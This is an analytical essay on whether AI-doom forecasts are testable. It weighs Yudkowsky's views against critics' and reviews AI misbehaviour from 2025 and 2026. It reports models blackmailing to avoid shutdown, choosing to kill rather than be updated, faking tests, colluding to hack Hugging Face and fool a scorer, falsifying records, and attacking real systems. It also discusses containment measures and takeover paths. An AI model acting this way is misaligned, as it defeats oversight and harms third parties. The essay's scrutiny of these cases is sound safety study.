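A boundary can also move while its wording stays the same. A pessimist might say from the start that the test comes when an AI "could take control", then decide after each release without incident that this model couldn't have done so. A boundary is fixed in practice only if it refers to something other people can check, such as whether a model completed a research project without human help.

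Yudkowsky has kept his wording fairly stable. He wrote about the "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, the 2025 book describes the gap between before and after, and the 2026 essay puts the change at the point where enough machine superintelligence exists to kill humanity if it tried. These are all versions of the same boundary, which gives some support to the view that he set it early and kept it. But none of them includes a measurement an outsider could use to tell whether a given model had crossed it. Barnett and colleagues don't name a threshold that he or Soares set and later moved.

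Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they don't know where the danger begins. In their book, they compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the one before, except the top one, which makes the ladder explode and kills everyone. The top rung is at a fixed height, but nobody can tell in advance which rung it is.

People who don't know where the boundary is can still estimate how likely it is to be at each stage. The pessimist in the earlier example spread a probability of 0.6 evenly over ten stages, so the chance that values visibly diverge at the next stage starts at 0.06. It rises to 0.06 / 0.70, or about 0.09, after five stages without visible divergence, and to about 0.13 after nine. A pessimist can therefore become more worried about the next model after each quiet release without moving the boundary, as long as they also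 become less sure that trained values will diverge at all.

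## Whether the end can be predicted without the path

When people ask why his theory yields so few predictions about the years before a disaster, Yudkowsky answers that it can be easier to foresee where a process will end than the steps on the way. In one version, a person may know where a rocket will land without being able to trace its flight. If he is right, a pessimist can expect trained values to fail in the decisive regime without making any prediction about next year's chatbots.

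In the 2024 discussion of MIRI's strategy, Barnett called this a cop-out. The near future is usually easier to predict than the distant future, and Barnett saw no good reason for AI to be an exception. The participants then exchanged examples from other fields.

### Climate, atoms and chess

One participant pointed out that people can make reasonable predictions about the climate in 2100 even though they can't predict the weather two months from now. Barnett replied that this compares an average with a single event, and that the fair comparison is between the climate in 2100 and the climate in 2040, which is no harder to predict. Another critic added that forecasting the climate of 2100 requires assuming a figure for carbon emissions in every year until then.

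The defender of Yudkowsky's view had better cases. Chemists can easily tell which stable substances a reaction will end with, while the unstable substances that form along the way may be hard even to observe. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can say when it will decay, but the chance that it is still intact after t minutes is

P(t) = (1/2)^t

After one minute the chance of this is one half, and after an hour it is about one in a billion billion. Even climate predictions can work this way. If the Gulf Stream will collapse before 2095, with 2050 as the middle estimate, people can be more confident that it will be gone in 2100 than about whether it will still flow in 2040. The defender's last example was Stockfish, a chess program that will certainly beat any human, even though no human can predict its moves.

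A critic replied that the pessimists' theory should answer some questions about the years before a disaster, though not necessarily all of them. For example, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can generally say where telescopes will see it in the meantime, even without knowing its colour. People who predicted that Covid-19 would infect millions within five months also had figures for the second month. Similarly, the prediction that a nuclear war would kill billions draws on an understanding of how one bomb could kill millions.

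### What the good cases share

In the cases that support Yudkowsky, the forecaster knows something that makes the path irrelevant. At a given temperature and pressure, a chemical mixture tends towards the state with the lowest free energy, whichever reactions take it there. Chemists can calculate free energy from measurements of the substances involved. An atom's chance of decaying in the next minute is the same however long it has already existed. In chess, the rules define winning, both players want to win, and Stockfish is so much stronger than its opponent that the opponent's choices hardly affect the result.

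People also learned these things from many earlier cases. Physicists know half-lives because they have watched large numbers of similar atoms. Out of 1,000 atoms with a half-life of one minute, about 500 remain after one minute and about 250 after two, which anyone with a detector can check. The single atom is the pessimists' best example because it gives no sign that it is about to decay, but we are confident about it only because we have observed many others like it.

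Barnett accepted the chemical example for this reason, and asked for a comparable reason to expect a particular end state after very capable AI arrives. Even if there were such a state, pessimists would need further evidence that everybody would be dead in it. Barnett found the chess example too vague to assess, and asked why people and AI would be in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, with all the humans on one side and all the AIs on the other. Barnett also asked whether the AI would want to win, and whether winning would mean killing everyone or only owning more.

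The rules of chess answer all these questions, but the dispute about AI is over whether the system would have aims it could achieve only if people lost. So the example supports only the claim that if a far more capable AI had aims incompatible with human survival, it would probably achieve them, and people wouldn't foresee how.

Another participant defended Yudkowsky without relying on any law. Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would fly, long before anyone built a working aircraft, because he could see that birds did. His guess was right, even though engineers later gave up the birdlike wings of early designs. Human brains similarly show that intelligence is physically possible, and it would be odd if they had reached its upper limit. Barnett agreed that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, and objected only to the step from there to a probability above 80 percent. One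 example shows that something can happen, which is much less than showing that it will happen by default. People's indifference to fitness, for instance, proves that selection can produce a mind with other aims, but leaves open how often that happens.

### Where trained values end up

*AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's June 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, contains something closer to a law. A system with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects the belief, so any training process that works pushes systems towards roughly the same accurate picture of the world. Training doesn't correct goals in this way, because very different goals can score equally well, as with the barn painter. Yudkowsky concludes that once a system's abilities begin to carry over to very new situations, they will carry over further than its alignment does.

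On this argument, different paths of development lead to similar abilities but not to similar goals. Pessimists predict that an AI's values will be almost anything other than what its developers intended. As Barnett and colleagues summarise the 2025 book, an AI's eventual motives are as hard to predict as the human taste for ice cream or the peacock's tail would have been in advance.

A forecast of that kind can be sound. Anyone who buys one ticket in a large lottery can be sure of losing without knowing which numbers will come up, because the draw is random. In a 2026 discussion, one commenter pointed out that current training methods, which begin by imitating people, do not pick at random from all possible minds. Another replied that pessimists don't need a random draw. They claim only that a mind of any intelligence could have any goal, and they argue separately, from the case of evolution,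 that training will miss the goal it aims at. That is a fair account of their position, but it means that evolution has to serve as the evidence in place of the thousand atoms, and Yudkowsky himself calls it "our one data point".

Christiano thinks human evolution is the wrong data point. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he prefers to compare AI training with animal breeding, because developers can shape the training on purpose. He thinks that people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely show both traits across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the process carefully, he would expect it to fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities. He calls this conclusion tentative. Both comparisons allow for an eventual breakdown, but at very different points, so choosing between them requires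 looking at the path.

The evolutionary story does imply something about the path. According to *AGI Ruin*, humans didn't abandon fitness when they took up farming, some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. They did so later, when a burst of new technology, including contraception, changed many things at once. Applied to AI, this suggests that trouble will come late, with many problems appearing together after a sharp gain in ability.

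Yudkowsky also makes a rough guess about the order in which the problems of superintelligence will appear. One of these problems is that a system may behave better than it is to deceive its developers. With nothing else to go on, he guesses that about half of the problems first appear after this one. That implies that about half should appear before it, and researchers could look for those. He doesn't give a date or a measured level of ability for any of them.

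### The 2022 list after four years

In the spring of 2026, lc, a user on LessWrong, the internet forum where much of this dispute takes place, went through the 43 points of *AGI Ruin* alongside Christiano's reply. lc is not an alignment researcher, but read the reviews others wrote in 2022, consulted people who know the field better, and tried to follow the research published since. Where a point seemed to imply something about existing models, lc checked it against those models. lc put a tick next to points that needed no comment.

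lc agreed with most of the list. lc accepted that building a weak, safe system doesn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous one, and that some problems may not appear until an AI could kill its programmers. lc also agreed with the point about evolution, that training hard on an exact target doesn't produce a mind that pursues that target in new conditions. But lc added that today's language models don't seem to have adopted any training target as a goal, so arguments that treat an AI as a single-minded maximiser need extra support. lc sided with Yudkowsky against Christiano on whether researchers can study later dangers early, because Yudkowsky had already granted that they could try.

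lc rejected several other points. Yudkowsky had written that nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones, meaning that useful abilities readily bring unwanted ones with them. lc thought this had turned out wrong in the way that matters, since companies were spending billions of dollars on training for particular skills, and those skills improved much faster than the rest. Yudkowsky had also argued that people can't check a plan that depends on things only the AI knows. lc replied that the models of April 2026 were far better than lc at finding security flaws in software, yet did almost nothing that lc couldn't have followed with an explanation.

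lc agreed with Yudkowsky that operating at a much higher level of intelligence is a drastic change for a system, but thought this was irrelevant because the methods that kept GPT-3 in line never had to work on GPT-5.4. Developers only had to get from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then to the next model. Yudkowsky also expected many problems to arise at once after a sharp gain in ability. lc judged that this gain had not yet come, although companies already used AI heavily in AI research.

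lc's main complaint was about wording. Phrases such as "far out-of-distribution", "sufficiently powerful" and "dangerous level of intelligence" carry most of the argument, and Yudkowsky doesn't define them. If they refer to the limit of intelligence, many of the points are hard to dispute, but they don't tell anyone what to expect from the next model. lc wanted to know at what level of ability a model will start trying to influence its own training, and whether developers can raise the level they can safely reach by setting traps for misbehaving models. *AGI Ruin* leaves these questions open. lc would have accepted that in a warning that AI might be dangerous, but not from someone so pessimistic about every technical approach.

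Christiano had described a path in which early powerful systems would learn from smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects that would involve many people at first and fewer over time. lc considered this a very good description, written in the days of GPT-3, of how companies were training and using AI in 2026. In the same reply, Christiano had also complained that Yudkowsky's predictions take effect only at some later time, which makes his record "impossible to assess". He argued that if twenty years of events had confirmed Yudkowsky's intuitions, those intuitions should help Yudkowsky predict something better than other people could. He offered to make competing predictions on any questions that Yudkowsky thought would show this.

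lc's answer to the rocket comparison was that some of the people who disagree with Yudkowsky about the landing site have predicted the flight rather well. A bystander has to consider that they may understand the mechanics better. This is a reasonable argument, but knowing how companies will train and use AI is different from knowing what an AI will want. Christiano's own forecast of the landing was not comfortable either. In 2022 he put the chance that humanity would lose control in this way at about 20 percent.

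### Objections to lc's verdict

Kokotajlo thought lc had exaggerated the gap between Yudkowsky and Christiano. An early version of the review described Yudkowsky as surrounded by people who had predicted the path precisely. Kokotajlo answered that this was basically just Christiano, who had made mistakes too. Christiano had lost a bet with Yudkowsky about mathematics, and he had recently told Kokotajlo that he now gave only a 40 percent chance to a slow transition, which he defined as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

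Another participant replied that several people had publicly agreed with Christiano's forecasts when he made them. This person had spent a lot of time on MIRI's writings and would have made bad predictions by relying on them, because MIRI seemed to expect an AI that improved itself within days or months, before anything comparable existed. Someone else pointed out that Yudkowsky left the speed open in his 2008 chapter and only urged people to be ready for the fastest plausible case. lc changed the sentence to refer to "some of the people" who argue with Yudkowsky, and Kokotajlo called that an improvement.

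Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed the verdict on red and blue cars. He argued that software engineering and AI research are exactly the skills that worried people would rather AI didn't have, and that models that become good engineers from one generation to the next also become good lawyers. Another participant leaned towards lc's view, because training on one skill seemed to improve others little, but found the question hard to settle without numbers. lc was sure that the companies had measured it.

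A further objection goes to the heart of lc's case, which relies on each model being only slightly different from the last. Ability can rise smoothly while danger does not. One commenter suggested a curve of this shape:

danger = max(0, x)

If x starts at −50 and rises by one unit a month, there is no danger for 50 months, and then the danger begins to grow. Developers could find GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 harmless and GPT-6 probably harmless, and then lose control of GPT-6.2, even though it improved on its predecessor no more than usual. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, an assessment from December 2023, similarly describes gradual, predictable improvement followed by a jump to superintelligence. Everything that had happened by the spring of 2026 is compatible with such a path, but also with one on which the danger never comes.

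lc's verdict also has a date. It came before July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. lc had written that the classic failures, such as resisting a change of instructions, were not showing up in practical settings, and that judgement describes the models of the spring. lc meant to keep revising the review, and agreed to withdraw the comments on one point after a reader objected that they attacked a weak version of it.

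At least one of Yudkowsky's predictions has a deadline. In September 2022 he opened a public betting market on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would find any useful pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to people working in AI and cognitive science in 2006. His bets lowered the market's probability to 25 percent. The market commits him to a testable prediction about how well people can interpret models, but it doesn't test his predictions about the goals models will have.

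### The Olympiad bet

The bet that Kokotajlo mentioned was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best secondary-school students attempt six very hard problems. About one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal. In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed how soon an AI could win gold. Christiano first put the chance of this by the end of 2025 below 4 percent, then raised it to 8 percent after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. Christiano set out the terms early in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI built before one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025 had to be able to win gold in that contest within its time limits.

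Christiano also worked out how much credit each man would deserve, treating Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16 percent. If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would be 0.16 / 0.08 = 2, so someone who had trusted the two equally could then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If none did, the ratio would be 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, so that person could trust Christiano about a tenth more than Yudkowsky.

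In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems within the time limits, which was enough for gold. A commenter on the terms thought this fell slightly short of the strict conditions but came close to a win for Yudkowsky, and Kokotajlo counts it as a win. The model failed on the sixth and hardest problem. Christiano had given an AI less than a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem in any of the four years, and that prediction held up better.

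The result should not change anyone's opinion of Yudkowsky or Christiano much. One reader objected from the start that doubling one's trust in Yudkowsky would be far too much, and suggested an increase of 5 percent. Christiano agreed that neither of them had thought about the question carefully. Both had also given probabilities well below one half. Another commenter guessed at the time that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16 percent. If so, those people deserve at least as much credit as Yudkowsky, whatever they think about AI's motives.

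The bet tested how fast AI would improve at mathematics. An AI could win a gold medal whether or not it had the values its developers intended, so the result is almost no evidence for or against the evolutionary prediction (the likelihood ratio is about 1). In an exchange with Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, one person called the bet "pretty weak and unrelated" to the risk of extinction, though they admired Christiano's readiness to bet.

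Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a claim that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that events would settle before the end of the world. Christiano offered a 25 percent chance that automation would make the economy grow by more than 10 percent a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky could win only by waiting until 2045, or once disaster was so close that there was no time left for four such years. He expected business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and thought both men would predict the next few years by extending current trends in straight lines.

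### Credit for expecting powerful AI

Long before ChatGPT, when many people found the idea absurd, pessimists correctly said that AI could become extremely capable. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without computers the size of planets. Those critics went quiet after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. The pessimists' prediction about AI's capabilities was important, and it was a success even by Lakatos's standard, which gives credit only for predictions that people would otherwise have thought improbable.

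It may also be the best evidence for the endpoint defence, because Yudkowsky foresaw the general result but was wrong about the route. According to one participant in the 2024 discussion, Yudkowsky expected a small group to write a self-improving program, dismissed attempts to build AI out of neural networks, and played down the importance of computing power. AI became powerful through neural networks anyway.

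But his own theory explains why this success doesn't carry over to values. He thinks reality corrects faulty abilities but not faulty goals, so many routes lead to high ability, while goals depend on the details of training. If so, a mistake about the route matters little when forecasting abilities but a great deal when forecasting goals. There was no particular reason to expect a program that a few people wrote from scratch to share human concerns, but there may be some reason to expect it of a network that begins by learning from an enormous body of human writing.

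One pessimist, writing when GPT-4 was among the best models, accepted part of this. They said nobody had known whether AI would first acquire general knowledge or the ability to pursue long-term goals. Knowledge came first, and they counted that as good news for alignment, though they still put the chance of disaster above 50 percent. They also pointed to a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book that does describe a path. Bostrom imagines decades in which smarter machines prove safer, events repeatedly discredit the alarmists, and a promising new system passes all its tests just before it turns on people.

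The optimist thought Bostrom's passage didn't fit, because its main example is an AI that pretends to be helpful in order to gain power, and language models showed no sign of doing that. The pessimist answered that Bostrom also allows for an AI that sincerely tries to please people until it becomes clever enough to find that putting electrodes in their brains pleases them more effectively. AI's good record favors Bostrom's passage over any theory that AI would be openly hostile from the beginning, but not over the optimists' view, which also implied a good record.

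The optimist then made a prediction about the path: within a few years models would become much better at pursuing goals on their own, and with ten to a thousand times more computing power they would still accept correction about as readily as before. The pessimist, asked in effect for a competing prediction, suspected that no evidence would distinguish the two views until it was too late to collect on a bet.

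## How each side reads the misbehaviour of 2025 and 2026

One complaint against Yudkowsky and Soares is that they dismiss a chatbot's kindness but accept its misbehaviour as support for their theory. Optimists may do the opposite and explain away the misbehaviour. Companies and outside testers recorded plenty of misbehaviour in 2025 and 2026, so both suspicions can be checked against actual cases.

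### Six cases of "alien drives"

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases from 2025:

1. An early version of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in tests, lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write self-spreading malware.
2. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic designed, nine out of ten models from several companies chose to kill a person rather than undergo an update.
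3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks by faking tests.
4. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
5. ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
6. Chatbots encouraged users' delusions, and some of those users became psychotic or suicidal.

Yudkowsky and Soares count all six as support for their theory that AIs have alien drives, which overlap with helpfulness only in typical situations.

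In the same answer, Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence", the phrase that Barnett and colleagues hold against them. The remark is mainly about what a model says about itself, so they can consistently discount what a model says and still count what it does as evidence. They note, for example, that ChatGPT will explain why nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, then encourage them itself hours into a conversation. But they also have to count good behaviour under the same strange conditions, and their list contains only failures.

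### What the original reports found

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, which Yudkowsky and Soares quote in their notes, describes the blackmail in more detail. In some tests, Anthropic told the final version of the model to consider the long-term consequences for its goals and left it no ethical way to preserve itself. The model then sometimes tried to blackmail people it believed were about to shut it down. Anthropic called such extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. In separate tests, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that an early version readily took part in sabotage when its standing instructions invited that kind of reasoning. Anthropic did not repeat those tests on the final version.

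The Jerusalem Post gives a very different figure, reporting blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96 percent of tested scenarios. The scenarios were set in a simulated company, where the model read emails suggesting that it would be shut down. In one run, it threatened to reveal an executive's affair. Both descriptions can be accurate because the rate depends on how strongly the testers pressure the model, but neither gives the rate in ordinary use.

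The cheating happened in more ordinary work. Yudkowsky and Soares say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated "regularly", while the Anthropic document they quote says "occasionally". More importantly, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) that models knew their cheating went against users' intentions and cheated anyway. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35 percent of impossible programming tasks, even when it was asked to say if a task was impossible.

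Grok's misbehaviour appeared without an elaborate test. xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Yudkowsky and Soares recount in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* that Musk complained Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated".

The number of known cases also depends on which companies test for misbehaviour, and a company that ran no tests would have had no cases on record. Claude appears most often in the laboratory examples, and Yudkowsky and Soares explain that Anthropic was the only company setting up the relevant tests.

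### Human drives

Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list looks like human behaviour. They point out that Hitler was a real person and was wildly antisemitic. They add that most chatbots don't behave like this, just as most people don't. They also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour making people more intelligent, should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to people.

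S.K., who answered the essay point by point on LessWrong, objected that almost no ordinary person would start playing MechaHitler after an employer's mild instruction about political correctness. S.K. also pointed to behaviour that is harder to call human, such as one ChatGPT version's fixation on spirals. Even if AIs had human drives, S.K. wrote, aligning them might be no easier than preventing Germans from embracing Nazism.

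Yudkowsky and Soares give a different answer in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* They regard a chatbot's personality as a mask and think the machinery that chooses the mask is what matters. On that view, Grok's MechaHitler persona is also a mask, and its ugliness doesn't reveal the machinery's goals. The better evidence for their view is how little it took to make Grok change masks.

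Anthropic later traced the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If that is right, the model was imitating human writing, though not human behaviour, and the blackmail is poor evidence of drives that nobody could have foreseen.

Whether the drives are human or alien matters less to the dispute than Barnett and colleagues suggest. The pessimists' core claim is that training gives models values that differ from the ones developers intended, and Anthropic did not intend to train a model that blackmails people, whether from human-like or alien drives. The human-drives reply bears on how bad the result would be if such a system had power.

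The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disputes that on two points in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* He thinks that learning from human text plausibly gives models human-like concepts of honesty and harm. He also thinks that an AI with alien motives might be reliable enough in practice, even in conditions unlike its training. But he shares the pessimists' alarm at having to rely on such motives to stop a very capable AI from seizing power.

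### Pleasing the grader

Since later training rewards answers that score well, a model might learn to aim at the score itself. Such a model would flatter people who reward flattery and cheat on any test where it could get away with cheating. This theory, that models learn to please their grader, is more specific than the evolutionary prediction and explains some of the six cases better than others. The same is true of the theory that models imitate what people have written.

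| Case | Explained by pleasing the grader? | Explained by imitating human writing? |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail and killing in fictional scenarios | Not easily | Yes, if models copy stories about hostile AI |
| Faked programming tests | Yes | Only partly |
| Flattery and encouraging delusions | Yes, if people rewarded agreement | Only partly |
| "MechaHitler" | Partly, if Grok was overeager to obey | Yes |

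The evolutionary prediction for all of these cases was that some divergence would appear under new enough conditions, but it didn't specify what form the divergence would take. It is even compatible with grader-pleasing, since the barn painter might like approving looks from its owner. So an AI that pleases its grader can't refute the evolutionary prediction, but the grader theory deserves more credit when its specific forecasts come true.

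S.K. mentions a result that helps distinguish between the explanations. In Tim Hua's August 2025 investigation, Kimi K2 encouraged delusions less than any other model tested. Its developers had trained it on checkable tasks and self-criticism rather than on flattering people. One model is weak evidence, but the grader theory predicts this difference, while a general theory of strange drives doesn't.

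Some optimists prefer the milder explanation that models misread what people want. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an alignment researcher, argued for it in late 2025 in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* In one experiment, a model acting as a stock trader used inside information when its managers hinted that they needed a profit. It almost never did so when its instructions strongly discouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concluded that the model had been trying to guess what its managers wanted. This explanation fits the trader but not models that cheat after being told plainly not to.

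### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested whether tens of thousands of AI agents could exploit known software flaws. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

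Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said that the agents wanted to steal solutions. After six days at OpenAI, METR's investigators concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, a check that OpenAI had never switched on.

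The agents understood that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's cheating and were generally inclined to help other agents. At least one refused because it considered the activity malicious. About 7 percent of the agents whose records METR examined had falsified some of those records, again to fool the scorer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

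Misreading can't explain the break-in, since the agents knew nobody wanted it. The grader theory explains most of it. But an agent that will do almost anything for a high score has, in a sense, adopted its training target. It resembles a man who fights for the chance to donate to a sperm bank, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from evolution relies on such people being very rare. So the break-in supports the claim that AI systems acquire values their developers didn't intend, but it fits the comparison with human evolution rather badly.

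The agents' sacrifices fit the grader theory less well. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer. They often believed they had already spoiled their chances and had little to lose, but an agent that cared only about its own score would still have had no reason to help. Perhaps training had also given them a liking for teamwork, or they were imitating human teams.

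OpenAI said its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, which is another difficulty for the evolutionary reading. If training taught them to cheat together, the break-in shows training going wrong under fairly familiar conditions, not values diverging because conditions were new. METR could not settle this, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose.

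Some invented numbers show how one incident can affect these theories differently. Suppose someone gives a probability of one third to each of three theories: that models acquire an odd mixture of drives, that they learn to seek high scores, and that they mostly acquire the values their developers intended. Suppose also that a large cheating incident by mid-2026 had a probability of 0.2 if the mixture theory is true, 0.5 if the score theory is true, and 0.05 if models have the intended values. After the incident, the probabilities are:

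- odd mixture: 0.067 / 0.25 = 0.27
- high scores: 0.167 / 0.25 = 0.67
- intended values: 0.017 / 0.25 = 0.07

The chance that models have unintended values rises from 0.67 to 0.93, but the mixture theory, which is closest to the evolutionary prediction, becomes slightly less likely. An optimist who already expected some large-scale cheating would use a figure above 0.05, and the probability of their view would fall less.

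In the LessWrong discussion of METR's report, one of the site's curators wrote that people had predicted such behaviour long ago. The curator had expected agents in general to pursue arbitrary goals deceptively and ruthlessly, but had not predicted in detail how they would reason, or foreseen that some would recruit others to sacrifice themselves. Another participant blamed the test, in which an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the target programs were impossible to exploit as instructed, so an agent given one of these could only fail or cheat. This makes the incident less typical of ordinary use, but Yudkowsky and Soares had said to look at strange, high-pressure situations.

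### Incidents at Anthropic

Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed during the summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened in tests of hacking ability. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but they had mistakenly connected it to the internet.

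That sounds like an honest mistake by Claude, so Anthropic tested this by editing one record to make it clearer that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic called the behaviour misaligned but narrow, noting that the models kept to the exercise they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. This is evidence against a hidden plan, but it is compatible with a model that gives too much weight to finishing its task, which training could produce by rewarding completed tasks.

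In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. For example, Claude submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the summer incidents. The grader theory explains these cases if finishing the task scored well in training. The evolutionary prediction also allows for them, but nobody could have derived them from it.

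### How rare the failures are

Optimists often call such failures rare, and by one count they are. After finding the four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious, which puts the rate at one in 120 million. But most of those records don't show what Claude does when it can reach a real target. An earlier search found three of the incidents in about 141,000 records, or one in 47,000. Those records came from hacking tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. Even that rate may be too low, because in many of those tests Claude may have had no real target within reach.

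The figures for the Hugging Face attack vary even more. At most a few percent of all the agents in the test took part, but more than half of those that found the message board did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined. The lowest figure is relevant to how often a company should expect trouble, while the highest is more relevant to the pessimists' argument, which concerns what AI systems do once they have the opportunity.

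### What would count against optimism

The claim that developers can fix a failure has the same weakness as the claim that conditions weren't new enough, because after each incident an optimist can say that the next version will behave better. The view that people can manage alignment by correction is testable only if it rules out some possible record of failures and repairs.

Garriga-Alonso's version rules out quite a lot. In the 2025 essay, Garriga-Alonso argued that models cheated much less than their training would suggest, and that every release seemed to reduce the cheating. The classic theory of misalignment, the essay added, predicts a lot of cheating, which people did not observe. By that reasoning, the events of July 2026 count in favour of the classic theory.

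In another discussion, Garriga-Alonso listed developments that would count against this optimism. They included values drifting further and further from one model to the next, and an apparently aligned model giving false results in safety research without any sign of this in its reasoning or internal activity. The July agents did not do the second of these, and they often stated in their reasoning that they planned to cheat.

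The misbehaviour counts less against Barnett and colleagues. They had named cheating for reward among the most plausible future risks, because existing models already did it, and they denied only that it makes extinction likely. Nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents wanted to kill anyone or take over the world. But Barnett and colleagues also argued that companies make models safer by observing problems and patching them, and the results of that process in 2026 are mixed.

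The blackmail is the best example of a successful repair, since Anthropic says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models. By conservation of expected evidence, anyone who counted the blackmail in favour of alien drives has to count its disappearance at least slightly against them. But Yudkowsky anticipated this kind of success. S.K. quotes him saying that companies might get AI-induced psychosis under control with patches that "push the weirdness further from view". Since both sides expect a patch to work on the behaviour it was aimed at, its success there is only weak evidence for either side.

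Models' behaviour in other situations is more informative. A later study on the Anthropic Alignment Science Blog reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but it also describes models altering records and hiding a code change. It would count against optimism if repairs kept failing to carry over like this, and against pessimism if a repair for blackmail also made models honest in tests that the repair's designers had never seen.

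Companies have also relied on restraining models, which is different from correcting their motives. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system the company installed after the summer that detects attempts to escape a test, blocks them and alerts a person. A review of its recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own containment software. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for internal evaluations in October. These measures may well prevent harm, but cutting off a model's internet access does not make the model more trustworthy. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

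Correction also requires people to notice problems in time. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company's first search missed it, and the company found it only in August. OpenAI's agents used unauthorised message boards for about two months before the attack. METR had so many records to read that it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the incident. In one case an AI analyst described a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

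The events of 2026 therefore refute the claim that each new release misbehaves less than the last, and they weaken the claim that correction is keeping up. They don't refute the claim that people can manage the problem, because the harm was limited, investigators learned a lot about the motives, and companies changed their methods. To keep that claim testable, an optimist could say now how long serious failures would have to go unnoticed, or how many years they would have to keep getting worse, to show that correction has failed. Barak has already made roughly this kind of commitment by forecasting that harm would grow if alignment were failing.

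### Changes of mind

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, lists five things she had got badly wrong before the investigation. She had expected a few agents escaping separately, not hundreds working together, and had assumed that they wanted the answers. She had not expected them to be willing to help one another or to try to falsify records. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

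At the end of August 2026, Cotra also predicted that leading AI agents would probably be able to set up and maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months. This prediction is about what agents will be able to do, not whether they will try. She added that later groups of agents might hide their tracks better, so people might not get another warning as clear before it was too late. The absence of such a warning would therefore be consistent with both her view and the optimists' view.

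Cotra's fears don't depend on the comparison with human evolution, and an AI that only wants to please its grader could still be dangerous. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes how an AI that wants only reward, approval and its own continued existence could take over. In that scenario, the AI sometimes evades its developers' control to get a little more of what it wants, and the evasions build on one another. An optimist who attributes the misbehaviour to a desire to please the grader, rather than to alien drives, still has to explain why this wouldn't happen.

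## What pessimists have said would change their minds

Cotra listed her surprises after the Hugging Face attack. It is harder to state publicly, before the evidence is in, which observation would change your confidence and by how much. A pessimist who has made such an advance commitment can't decide afterwards that the test was too easy, so making one is the most direct answer to the charge that pessimists can postpone the test for ever.

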